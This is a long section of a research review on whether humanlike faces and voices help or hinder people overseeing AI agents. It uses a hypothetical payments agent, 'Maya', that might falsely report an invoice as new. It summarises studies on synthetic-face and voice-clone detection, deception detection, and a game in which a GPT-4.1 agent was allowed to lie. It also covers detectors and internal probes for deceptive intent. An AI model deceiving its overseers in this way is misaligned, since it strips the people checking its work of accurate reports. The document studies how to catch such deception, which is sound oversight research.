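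Scott-Sharoni's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the results but not how much they would matter in practice. The trivia result is also a correlation with participants' own ratings. People who were sure of their answers may have been harder to sway and also rated the agent more generously.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) attributes the pattern to automation bias, specifically the belief that machines are objective. On this account, a robotic voice reminds participants that they are dealing with a machine, so they defer to it. Scott-Sharoni combines this explanation with the theory that people apply social rules to computers. People expect a machine to perform well, and when it also sounds human, they unconsciously expect it to perform well socially too, and then hold its failures against it.

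Scott-Sharoni's finding that people followed the robotic agent more on moral questions suggests that something besides perceived objectivity was involved. Belief in objectivity alone should give the robotic agent its greatest advantage on questions with correct answers. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) reports research in which people conformed more to an AI when counting things, but more to a human when deciding what an image meant. Moral questions are closer to the image task, though the comparison is imperfect because both of Scott-Sharoni's agents were AI.

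The retaliation in the game fits social rules better, since people often punish a partner who betrays them. In the other tasks, a humanlike voice may have made an answer sound like a personal opinion, which people feel free to reject. The agents differed in social intelligence as well as sound, so people may have been reacting to what the humanlike agent said. Unease is a less likely cause, because participants liked that agent better.

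Other experiments suggest that a humanlike voice does not always reduce influence. *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023) tested a voice agent in twenty teams of at least three people on a problem-solving task. The agent's helpfulness affected trust and team performance, but how human its voice sounded did not, though twenty teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. *Too much is as bad as too little* (2025), an experiment with 84 people, found less behavioural trust in an automated vehicle with both a name and emotions than in one with emotions alone. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) describes the wider evidence on humanlike features and cooperation as mixed and variable across cultures.

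Georgia Tech presents the robotic voice as the better choice where safety depends on compliance, as with a robotic guide dog. An overseer such as the clerk has a different job, which is to refuse when Maya is wrong. Participants in the moral experiment followed the humanlike agent less whether it was moral or immoral, so they seem to have become more reluctant to follow it in general rather than better at judging when they should.

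This is consistent with the finding that people believe false answers more when they hear them than when they read them, because Gaiser and Utz compared a voice with text, whereas Scott-Sharoni compared two voices. A robotic voice could combine the disadvantages of speech with people's deference to machines, so replacing Maya's voice with a robotic one may be no safer for the clerk.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

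Most of these experiments involved a single short session, but the one in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lasted 28 days. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

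The study measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It didn't test error detection, so it can't show whether a voice makes people better or worse overseers.

After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among voice users than among text users. The coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with heavier daily use. Among heavier users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those with text.

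Adjusting for usage makes these results harder to interpret. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, so the format affected how long they talked. Once researchers compare only people with equal usage, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. Participants also chose how much to talk, and loneliness may have led some of them to talk more.

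A clerk who works with Maya all day would spend far more time with her than the typical participant spent with ChatGPT, though on payments rather than personal matters. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Such dependence could weaken oversight if it made the clerk reluctant to correct Maya or switch her off. To test this, researchers would have to give participants faulty work to check at the start and end of the four weeks.

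## Tests of whether people can recognise artificial faces and voices

An uncanny response could be useful if it warned people that a face or voice was artificial. Early synthetic faces often caused unease, but Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that newer methods can produce faces realistic enough to cross the uncanny valley.

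In the standard test, participants see or hear a mixture of real and synthetic items, usually half of each, and classify every item as real or artificial. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and so does calling everything real when the split is equal. Many researchers therefore also calculate d′, which measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of item, and c, which measures their bias towards one answer. A negative c means that people readily call things real. A negative d′ means that they call synthetic items real more often than they do real ones.

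### Synthetic faces that seemed more human than real ones

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) matched 400 synthetic faces with photographs of 400 real people of similar age, race and appearance. The synthetic faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one program learns to generate faces until another can no longer tell them from photographs. The 315 participants correctly classified only 48.2% of the faces as real or synthetic.

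According to Scientific American, a separate group rated the synthetic faces 4.82 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, compared with 4.48 for the real ones. The raters were giving first impressions of strangers' photographs and had no advice or work to judge. The magazine also reported that participants overwhelmingly recognised some of the fakes, so average accuracy near 50% doesn't mean every synthetic face is convincing.

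Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, tested only the White faces from this set. Their 124 participants, all White Americans, judged the synthetic faces to be human 65.9% of the time and the real ones 51.1% of the time (d′ = −0.49). The team calls this effect hyperrealism.

The effect did not extend to non-White faces. Miller and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that participants judged non-White faces to be human about half the time, whether the faces were synthetic (50.5%) or real (51.3%). The likely reason is that about 69% of the faces in the generator's training data were White.

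Miller and colleagues explain hyperrealism with face-space theory, which treats every face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces differ. The average face is at the centre, and most real faces are near it. A generator that learns from many photographs tends to produce faces even closer to the centre. To test this, the team asked 610 other people, who did not know that any of the faces were synthetic, to rate them on 14 qualities. The synthetic faces seemed more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. Participants in the first experiment had taken good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, although both were more typical of the synthetic faces. A program that used the ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so people could see the relevant differences but misread them.

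The quality closest to an uncanny response was how alive the eyes looked. People were more likely to judge a face human if its eyes looked alive. But the eyes of the synthetic faces looked no less alive than those of the real faces, so a sense of lifelessness could not have helped people tell the two apart.

### Newer faces and pooled results

Faces made by diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, produced different results. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 saw a mixture of photographs and faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. They called about 74% of the real faces real but only 43% of the synthetic ones, so there was no hyperrealism. Their accuracy was 65.5% and their average d′ was 0.85. Hyperrealism therefore seems to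 depend on the generator and the faces, and could reappear with a later generator.

These participants said they relied heavily on whether the eyes looked alive, rating their reliance 3.98 out of 5 on average. Those who relied on it more were no more accurate. Smooth skin was the only one of eight cues for which greater reliance was associated with better accuracy.

A face can also look less real and still seem more trustworthy. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes research in which 169 people classified 58.4% of faces correctly. Diffusion faces seemed less realistic than GAN faces, yet a second group rated them the most trustworthy, at 4.70 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real ones.

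Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, only slightly better than chance. For people with no bias towards either answer, that is a d′ of about 0.3. Accuracy was higher for real faces than for synthetic ones.

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covers audio, images, text and video. It describes detection as consistently at chance level, but its estimate for audio was 62%, with an interval from 38% to 83% based on eight results. That interval is compatible with both guessing and fairly good detection. The result depends heavily on which fakes the researchers chose.

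### Exceptional face recognisers and short training

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. In *Too good to be true*, James Dunn and colleagues tested how well 36 of them and 89 motivated people with above-average but not exceptional skills could tell AI-generated faces from real ones. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers were 57.3% accurate and the others 50.7%. The super-recognisers tended to treat a very average face as a sign of AI, whereas the others wrongly took older-looking faces to be real. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, but combining those of eight other people did not.

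The super-recognisers' advantage was small, and some people with ordinary face recognition did better than some of them. The faces came from StyleGAN2, the generator used in the 2022 study, so the experiment can't show how super-recognisers would do with faces from newer generators.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, and tested whether about five minutes of training would help people spot them. In the training, participants saw synthetic faces with flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then practised on up to 20 faces with feedback. The table's share of real faces rejected is an estimate based on each group's average d′ and threshold.

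| Group | Synthetic faces caught | Real faces rejected (estimate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 |

The trained super-recognisers caught many more fakes without rejecting more real faces. Trained ordinary participants also caught more fakes, but they called about half of both the real and the synthetic faces fake. Training had stopped them from preferring the synthetic faces and raised their accuracy to chance.

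Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Trained participants also spent nearly twice as long on each face, which may account for some of the improvement. The training relies on flaws that a better generator won't produce.

Other attempts at training have had modest or mixed results. Nightingale and Farid raised accuracy to 59.0% with training and feedback on every face, and Stockner and colleagues found average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments designed to improve detection. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found mixed results. Ivory and colleagues note that some training has made people more sceptical without making them more accurate.

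### Cloned voices

A voice clone copies a particular person's voice from a recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a real voice and the other its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips were of two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes 11% of the time.

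Another 300 listeners knew that some voices were artificial. They correctly classified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

Ivory and colleagues, whose listeners could play each short clip only once, found lower accuracy (54%, d′ = 0.20). The same people had done much better with faces, but skill with faces accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices. A firm therefore could not assume that a clerk who is good at spotting synthetic faces would also recognise a cloned voice.

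*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did not find voice clones more convincing than real voices, although White GAN faces have been found more convincing than real faces.

The largest listening study suggests that people doubt real voices more than they did in 2021. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game and compared them with results from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more sceptical, not worse at hearing signs of synthesis.

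Greater scepticism can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would have led listeners to catch more fakes. The percentages imply that d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 while c rose from 0 to about +0.1, so the 2026 players were both more suspicious and worse at telling real voices from fake ones. The two studies used different recordings and self-selected players, so public attitudes may not fully explain the change.

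Players learned the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, and it did not improve further after about 20. Some of this gain may have come from weaker players giving up. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, at 61.3%.

### Video

People seem to recognise artificial faces better in video than in still pictures. The University of Florida (2026) reports a study in which participants performed at chance with still pictures, while programs were up to 97% accurate. With video, the programs performed at chance and people outperformed them.

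In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly classified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes (d′ of about 1.4). This is far better than most results for still faces, but participants still mistook more than a quarter of the deepfakes for real videos. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants judged whether the speaker in a clip was the person named. They accepted a similar share of the manipulated clips, over 25%, with rates from about 8% to 32% depending on the kind of video.

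Both studies used recordings. In a live call, a clerk could ask an unexpected question, but the caller could also hurry the clerk or appeal to authority. Barrington and colleagues point out that most automatic detectors work on recordings, not live calls.

### Confidence

Mistakes would matter less if people knew when they were guessing, but in Miller and colleagues' experiment, participants who misjudged more of the synthetic faces were more confident about those faces (r = .39). Dunn and colleagues found that only super-recognisers were more likely to be right when they felt sure. In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, Gilbert (2026) links misplaced confidence to outdated clues, such as distorted teeth or glasses that merge into the skin.

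Ivory and colleagues measured how well confidence separated each person's right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, but participants were about as confident with voices (3.79 out of 5) as with faces (3.74). A listener's certainty that a voice is real is therefore almost no evidence that it is.

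Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with video. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, but they judged the deepfakes less accurately.

### When an overseer needs to know who is speaking

Recognising synthetic faces doesn't help the clerk check Maya's payments, but it matters more if the clerk could mistake an agent for a colleague. If the firm requires two people to approve large transfers, and an agent with a human name and face approves one in the company's chat, the clerk may count that as the second person's approval. A clear label would prevent this mistake even if the clerk couldn't tell that the face was synthetic.

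An agent or a criminal could also impersonate someone whose instructions the clerk follows. Müller and Choong cite a case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment did not know the speakers, so a clerk might be better at recognising a fake of a familiar manager. But familiarity may not be enough, since Kramer and colleagues found that AI-generated pictures of familiar faces were indistinguishable from photographs.

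Tests may also overstate how well people would do at work. Participants know that fakes are present and usually see as many fakes as real items, whereas the clerk has little reason to suspect any particular call. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 calls from the finance director is a clone, and that the clerk does as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners. If a call sounds fake, then by Bayes' rule:

P(clone | sounds fake) = (0.001 × 0.608) ÷ (0.001 × 0.608 + 0.999 × 0.326) ≈ 0.19%

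The chance that a call is a clone is about 1 in 540 if it sounds fake and about 1 in 1,700 if it sounds real. A clerk who refused every call that sounded fake would turn away about a third of the director's real calls and still obey 39% of the cloned ones. Calling the director back on a known number would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds.

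## Whether a face or voice helps people catch a lying agent

If Maya tells a clerk that an invoice is new although the agent has found a record of an earlier payment, the clerk won't detect the lie just by recognising that her face is synthetic. If a human colleague told the same lie, the clerk might hope to notice a nervous glance or a catch in the voice. Decades of experiments suggest that such signs are little help even when the liar is human, and an agent doesn't have to show any.

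### Lies between people

In a typical experiment, judges watch or listen to strangers for about 50 seconds each and decide who is lying, with no way to check the facts. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

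Bond and DePaulo calculate an average d′ of 0.24. If believing a statement counts as accepting it, the two percentages give a c of about −0.18, a slight bias towards belief. In experiments where judges caught more lies, they also misjudged more truths. The judges in different experiments therefore differed more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued in 1969 that liars' movements reveal feelings they are trying to hide, which they called "leakage". They expected more of it in the hands and feet than in the face, which people control better. The evidence for leakage is weak. A 2003 meta-analysis led by DePaulo examined 158 possible cues and found that most were unrelated to lying and most of the rest were only weakly related to it. Judges who saw only a speaker's face or only the body, without sound,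 did no better than chance.

Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 meta-analysis of the cues that influence judges, found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (r = .59). These beliefs can count against honest people. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of statements from speakers with little at stake, but only 47% from speakers with a strong motive to be believed, some of whom were telling the truth. A generated face that always looks calm and capable would seem honest by the same standards.

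Levine's truth-default theory explains why people tend to believe others. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises the theory as saying that people assume honesty because most statements are honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. They become suspicious only when something disrupts this assumption, such as a hidden goal, an inconsistency or a warning from somebody else. Assuming honesty works well with mostly honest colleagues, but whether it works with an agent depends on how often that agent deceives, which the person overseeing it can't learn from its manner.

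### Video, sound and text

Bond and DePaulo also compared the ways in which judges received the statements:

| What judges received | Statements believed | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |

These averages come from different experiments, so comparisons within the same experiment are a better guide. In those, judges did worse with silent video than with sound alone (by 0.37 standard deviations), video and sound together (0.44) or a written transcript (0.28), though the transcript figure is based on only ten comparisons. Adding video to sound improved accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

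Judges who read transcripts were about as accurate as those who could hear the speaker, but they believed fewer statements than judges who had both video and sound. On this evidence, reading a transcript makes people somewhat warier but no better at detecting lies.

Gaiser and Utz, by contrast, found that readers were better than listeners at telling accurate answers from false ones. The results may differ because Gaiser and Utz used a smart speaker reading prepared text, whereas a human liar's voice may contain a few faint cues that make up for the disadvantages of listening. Maya is more like the smart speaker, so the clerk would probably do better reading her words on a screen.

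### Why a generated face need not give anything away

Leakage, where it exists, depends on a physical link between a person's face and their knowledge of the truth and fear of being caught. Maya's face may have no such link. In a common arrangement, a language model writes a sentence, a speech program reads it aloud, and an animation program moves the lips and adds an expression that suits the words. The animation program never receives the record of the earlier payment, so it produces the same face for "this invoice is new" whether the sentence is true or false. If the language model chooses the expression itself, it can add a reassuring smile to a false sentence.

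The link between an agent's face and its deception can be indirect. In *Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024), a robot told false stories to schoolchildren, with facial expressions taken from a recording of a laboratory member reading the scripts. Any signs of lying in its face would therefore have come from that person. The researchers also made the robot keep eye contact with the pupils, so it never looked away, which is the sign people most expect from a liar.

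Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, make the same point about competence, noting that an agent can generate confidence, warmth and apparent empathy regardless of how well it performs. If a single model generates both the words and the sound of the voice, its tone might still differ slightly when it is deceiving somebody. But researchers would have to measure such a difference, and people could not rely on their experience with human liars to recognize it.

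Like an eerie face that never changes, an expression that is equally common with true and false reports tells the clerk nothing. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, also shows how such a cue can mislead:

odds of a lie after the cue = odds before × P(cue | lie) ÷ P(cue | truth)

Suppose that 2% of Maya's reports are lies, and that she smiles during 80% of her lies and 80% of her true reports. The likelihood ratio of a smile is 1, so seeing one leaves the odds of a lie at 1 to 49.

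But the smile does harm if the clerk reads it as a sign of honesty. Suppose the clerk assumes a liar would smile only half as often as an honest agent. The clerk halves the odds of a lie to 1 to 98 and believes about 1% of the smiling reports are lies. Checking a report costs £2 of the clerk's time and exposes any lie, while a lie that gets through costs £150. At the true rate of 2%, an unchecked report costs £3 on average, so checking is worthwhile. At the imagined rate of 1%, it seems to cost only about £1.50, so the clerk stops checking smiling reports. Over 1,000 reports, the clerk skips 800 checks and saves £1,600, but 16 lies get through and cost £2,400.

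In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who had already seen a speaker were only slightly more accurate than those who had not (55.9% against 52.3%). The clerk will get to know Maya's usual manner over months of work, but this can help the clerk spot a lie only if her manner changes when she lies.

### People who lie through an avatar

Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested how well people spot lies when the speaker's real face is hidden. They took webcam recordings of 80 people, each telling one true and one invented story about somebody they knew. They used Microsoft Teams to make one version with smoother skin and a virtual background, and another in which an animated avatar replaced the speaker. Each of 2,000 Americans judged six recordings, half of them lies, and could double their pay by getting at least five right. Some saw only one kind of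 recording, while others saw a mixture.

| Recordings | Trustworthiness (0 to 1) | Stories believed | Stories judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind only: original | 0.51 | 59.9% | 52.3% |
| One kind only: avatar | 0.49 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Mixture: original | 0.50 | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| Mixture: avatar | 0.42 | 57.7% | 53.4% |

The avatars made speakers seem less trustworthy, by about 0.1 standard deviations when participants saw only avatars and 0.3 when they saw both avatars and real faces. Some participants called the avatars "weird" or "off". Yet participants believed the avatars about as often as the real faces and were not measurably better or worse at spotting their lies. The researchers did not measure eeriness, but the results count against the idea that an unsettling face protects people from deception.

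Participants did change how they made their decisions. When asked what had most influenced their last judgement, 42% of those who saw an original recording mentioned gaze and eye contact, compared with 17% of those who saw an avatar. Those who saw an avatar were more likely to mention consistency in the story (29%, compared with 16%) and twice as likely to mention vocal tone. Participants knew nothing about the people in the stories and could not check the stories, so paying more attention to them would not necessarily have helped. The clerk can check a claim against an order book, so paying less attention to a face and more to a claim might be more useful at work.

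Navajas Fernández and colleagues argue that the stable accuracy counts against leakage theories, which predict that hiding the face should make lies harder to catch. The experiments were a weak test of that prediction. They could reliably detect changes of three to five percentage points, but people in the first experiment were only 2.3 points above chance with the original recordings. The researchers would probably have missed the change even if the avatars had removed that entire advantage. It is safer to conclude that the speakers' faces helped little to begin with, which agrees with Bond and DePaulo. The voices were human, so they could still have contained cues that Maya's synthetic voice would lack.

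### Lying robots and language models

Few experiments have compared humanlike and plain presentation when the machine is lying. Salem and Sumi made one such comparison using Furhat, a robotic head with a face projected onto a mask. The robot told ten short stories to 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. Eight of the stories were deceptive, including one about eating penguins in Suriname. Half of the pupils saw a human face and the other half saw an anime face.

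Most pupils believed the false stories. Salem and Sumi report that Furhat's anime face was somewhat less persuasive than its human one, which they attribute to the anime face seeming less like a social being. If the result is right, pupils were less persuaded by the face that people in Salem and Sumi's earlier research had found warmer and more likeable.

The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if 10 of the 11 pupils who saw the human face had believed a story and only 5 of the 11 who saw the anime face had, the difference would not have been significant (p = .06). Pupils also sat in groups of two to four, so they could have influenced each other. With only two true stories, it would be hard to tell whether the anime face helped pupils recognise the false ones or made them doubt the robot in general. Both versions had a face and a human voice, so the experiment doesn't show how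 either would compare with a text log.

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which used text chatbots in a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players could ask each of two agents up to four questions about an incident, such as a hacked email account, before deciding which one to shut down. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told one to answer truthfully and allowed the other to lie whenever it chose.

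Players identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. Choosing between two agents is easier than judging one alone, so d′ has a different formula:

d′ = √2 × z(0.566) ≈ 0.24

This matches Bond and DePaulo's average for human liars. The tasks differ too much for the match to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that people find lying machines easier to catch. The game also can't measure the tendency to assume honesty, because the players, unlike the clerk, were told that one agent was deceptive.

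The deceptive agent's wording contained clues. It hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and it asked three times as many questions back. A simple statistical model that used these features and answer length identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time. Even choosing whichever agent used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games, more often than the players were.

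The players seem to have looked for the wrong things. About two-thirds asked both agents much the same questions, and more than a third accused an agent directly. Players who made accusations were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not, although this gap could be due to chance. Asking more questions did not reliably help either. But the statistical model had an advantage over the players because it learned from hundreds of games with known answers, while most players had no such feedback before they chose.

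The clerk shouldn't expect to catch Maya by counting hedges, because the traces came from one model in three invented scenarios and an honest agent should also hedge when it is unsure. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that programs that had detected deception well in other collections of text did little better than chance on arguments in which lying was separate from factual error. Verbal signs of lying in one setting may therefore be absent in another.

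*RogueAI* could also read the agents' answers aloud, with a different synthetic voice for each agent. Candussio and colleagues did not compare games with and without speech, so their study can't show whether a voice helps or hinders players. Most research on lying language models can't answer this question either, because the models play hidden-identity games against each other. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), an AI judge identified the deceivers less often in games of Mafia between language models than in games between people, but no human judged the models. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a text version of Among Us, and notes that it left out nonverbal cues and human players.

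In a direct test, an agent would give the same true and false reports, word for word, as text, as speech and through a talking face. Participants would need access to records, as the clerk has, and the lies would have to be rare. Researchers could then calculate d′ and c for each presentation and count how often participants opened the records.

### Displays linked to what the system has found

A generated face lacks a link between the agent's internal state and its expression, but a designer could build one. Researchers have experimented with this for two decades. *Catch Me If You Can* (2005) put facial clues to deception on a talking head that presented films and on an opponent in a dice game. Endrass, Haering and colleagues (2014) tried similar clues on a robot in *Simulating Deceptive Cues of Joy in Humanoid Robots*. People can use such a link. In a laboratory guessing game, participants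 did better when a robot's glance revealed what it had picked.

Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboLeaks*, propose robots that reveal their own deception through behaviour that looks unintentional, partly to limit the loss of trust that deception can cause. They plan an experiment in which a robot would play a problem-solving game with students, with the students' trust, engagement and impressions of the robot as the listed outcomes. An overseer would instead need to know how many lies people caught and how many true statements they wrongly doubted.

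Mismatched behaviour can also arouse suspicion without any deliberate link. *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal* (2012) found that a robot seemed more sincere when its gestures fitted its speech, although rare mismatches did no harm over a longer interaction. If Maya smiled while reporting a failed payment, the clerk might look more closely. But the mismatch would more likely come from an animation fault than from a lie, so the clerk would waste time checking honest reports and would still not suspect a lying agent that was well animated.

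The designers of a robot that shows signs of lying know when it is lying because they wrote the lies, but a firm that uses Maya has no such knowledge. Some other part of the system would have to detect a false report before her face could show that it was false. A measure of uncertainty, like a hesitant voice, could flag likely mistakes but not deliberate lies. To catch those, the software would have to find a conflict between what Maya says and the agent's records.

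Suppose a program compares each of Maya's reports with the results of the agent's own searches, and flags 70% of the false reports and 2% of the true ones. These rates are invented, and a real program would need testing on known lies. A false report is 35 times as likely to be flagged as a true one, so a flag raises the odds of a lie from 1:49 to 35:49, or the probability from 2% to about 42%. If the clerk instead judged Maya's manner as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges assessed human speakers, an impression that she was lying would raise the probability from 2% to only about 2.4%.

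Such a program would catch false statements more easily than misleading true ones. Salem and Sumi give the example of a car dealer who praises the wheels to distract a buyer from the engine. Maya could likewise talk accurately about a supplier's good record and never mention the earlier payment. To catch this, the program would have to search for relevant facts she left out.

A display could also show the clerk measurements taken inside the model. Candussio and colleagues cite research in which the internal activity of reasoning models reflected deceptive intent even when their answers seemed cooperative. The display would be only as reliable as the measurement, and showing it through Maya's expression would not make it more reliable.

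People also have to act on a warning. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 true and false answers about people's plans. A program on its own classified them with 69% accuracy. When human judges saw its verdict and could overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* similarly describes people wrongly dismissing an AI system's confident judgement that somebody is lying. Truth-default theory would predict this if people don't treat the AI's verdict as a strong enough reason for suspicion.

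The clerk is in a better position than those judges, who had only the statement and the program's assessment of it. A warning that quotes Maya's claim next to the record of the earlier payment lets the clerk see the contradiction and check it. If the same program only made Maya frown, the clerk would have to guess why and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

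## Evidence from AI systems in use

Researchers running an experiment decide who sees which interface and usually know which answers are wrong. In everyday use, people pick their own chatbots and agents, and errors often go unidentified. Records of everyday use still have one advantage over most experiments, because people ask about things that matter to them and may have their own money at stake.

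### How often people question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers together with what the user wrote next. The answers came from two collections of English conversations, the latest from October 2025. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and they used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to have them collected.

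A language model sorted the replies into four groups:

- Checking: the user asked for evidence or confirmation, for example "What is your source?"
- Challenging: the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction.
- Accepting: the user carried on without visibly doing either.
- Not qualifying: the answer contained nothing to check, or the reply was unrelated or unclear.

About three-quarters of the replies fell into the first three groups. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed 200 of the model's "checking" labels and 200 of its "challenging" labels and agreed with about 90% of them. If the model missed no replies that checked or challenged the answer, the true rate would be about 26%, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many it missed.

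The rate doesn't show whether users questioned the wrong answers. Suppose 10% of answers were wrong. Users who questioned 28.7% of answers at random would have a d′ of 0. Users who questioned 90% of the wrong answers and 21.9% of the right ones would have the same overall rate, but a d′ of about 2.1. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so their data fit either case.

The records also leave out clicks on links and visits to other websites, so someone who looked up an answer and found it correct would count as accepting it without checking. Answers that users never replied to don't appear at all. People may also be more likely to share a conversation in which a chatbot said something foolish, which might help explain the higher rate in ShareChat.

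### Which answers people question

Chatbots often mention evidence without showing it. A word search found references to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers that users could check, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Biswas and Lin estimate that about a third of the search's matches were wrong, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. Maya would do the same if she said "I checked the order book" without showing the order.

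Biswas and Lin then compared answers that had a certain feature with answers that did not, adjusting for topic, length and other differences. They report the result as a relative risk ratio, which for checking is:

relative risk ratio = [P(check) ÷ P(accept) with the feature] ÷ [P(check) ÷ P(accept) without it]

A ratio above 1 means that people were more inclined to check, relative to accepting, when the answer had the feature.

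| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging or stated uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| A suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| A written web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| A refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

People questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. A link may give people something specific to question, but users who already had doubts may have asked for the link. Similarly, chatbots may hedge more on hard questions, where people would have doubted the answers anyway. The ratios therefore don't show what would happen if a designer added links or hedges to Maya's reports.

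Hedging was the only feature clearly more associated with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. It was larger in conversations about technical problems, where the ratio was 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging. This weakly supports the suggestion by Cohn and colleagues that a voice should sound uncertain when the model is, because users seem to respond to written uncertainty by asking for more evidence.

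Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's reply poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, they scored 0.55, while the topic, the purpose of the request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers that users could check, users questioned about 71% or more of them. If every user had questioned 28.7% of answers at random, about 2.6% of five-answer conversations would have reached that level. About 14% of conversations on technical help were in the sceptical tenth, compared with 5% of those on writing.

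Biswas and Lin found that users who questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than users who accepted it. Most of this gap disappeared when they compared replies within the same conversation. Some users therefore seem more doubtful, or some tasks seem to prompt more doubt, throughout a conversation. This fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that some participants checked every answer and others checked none.

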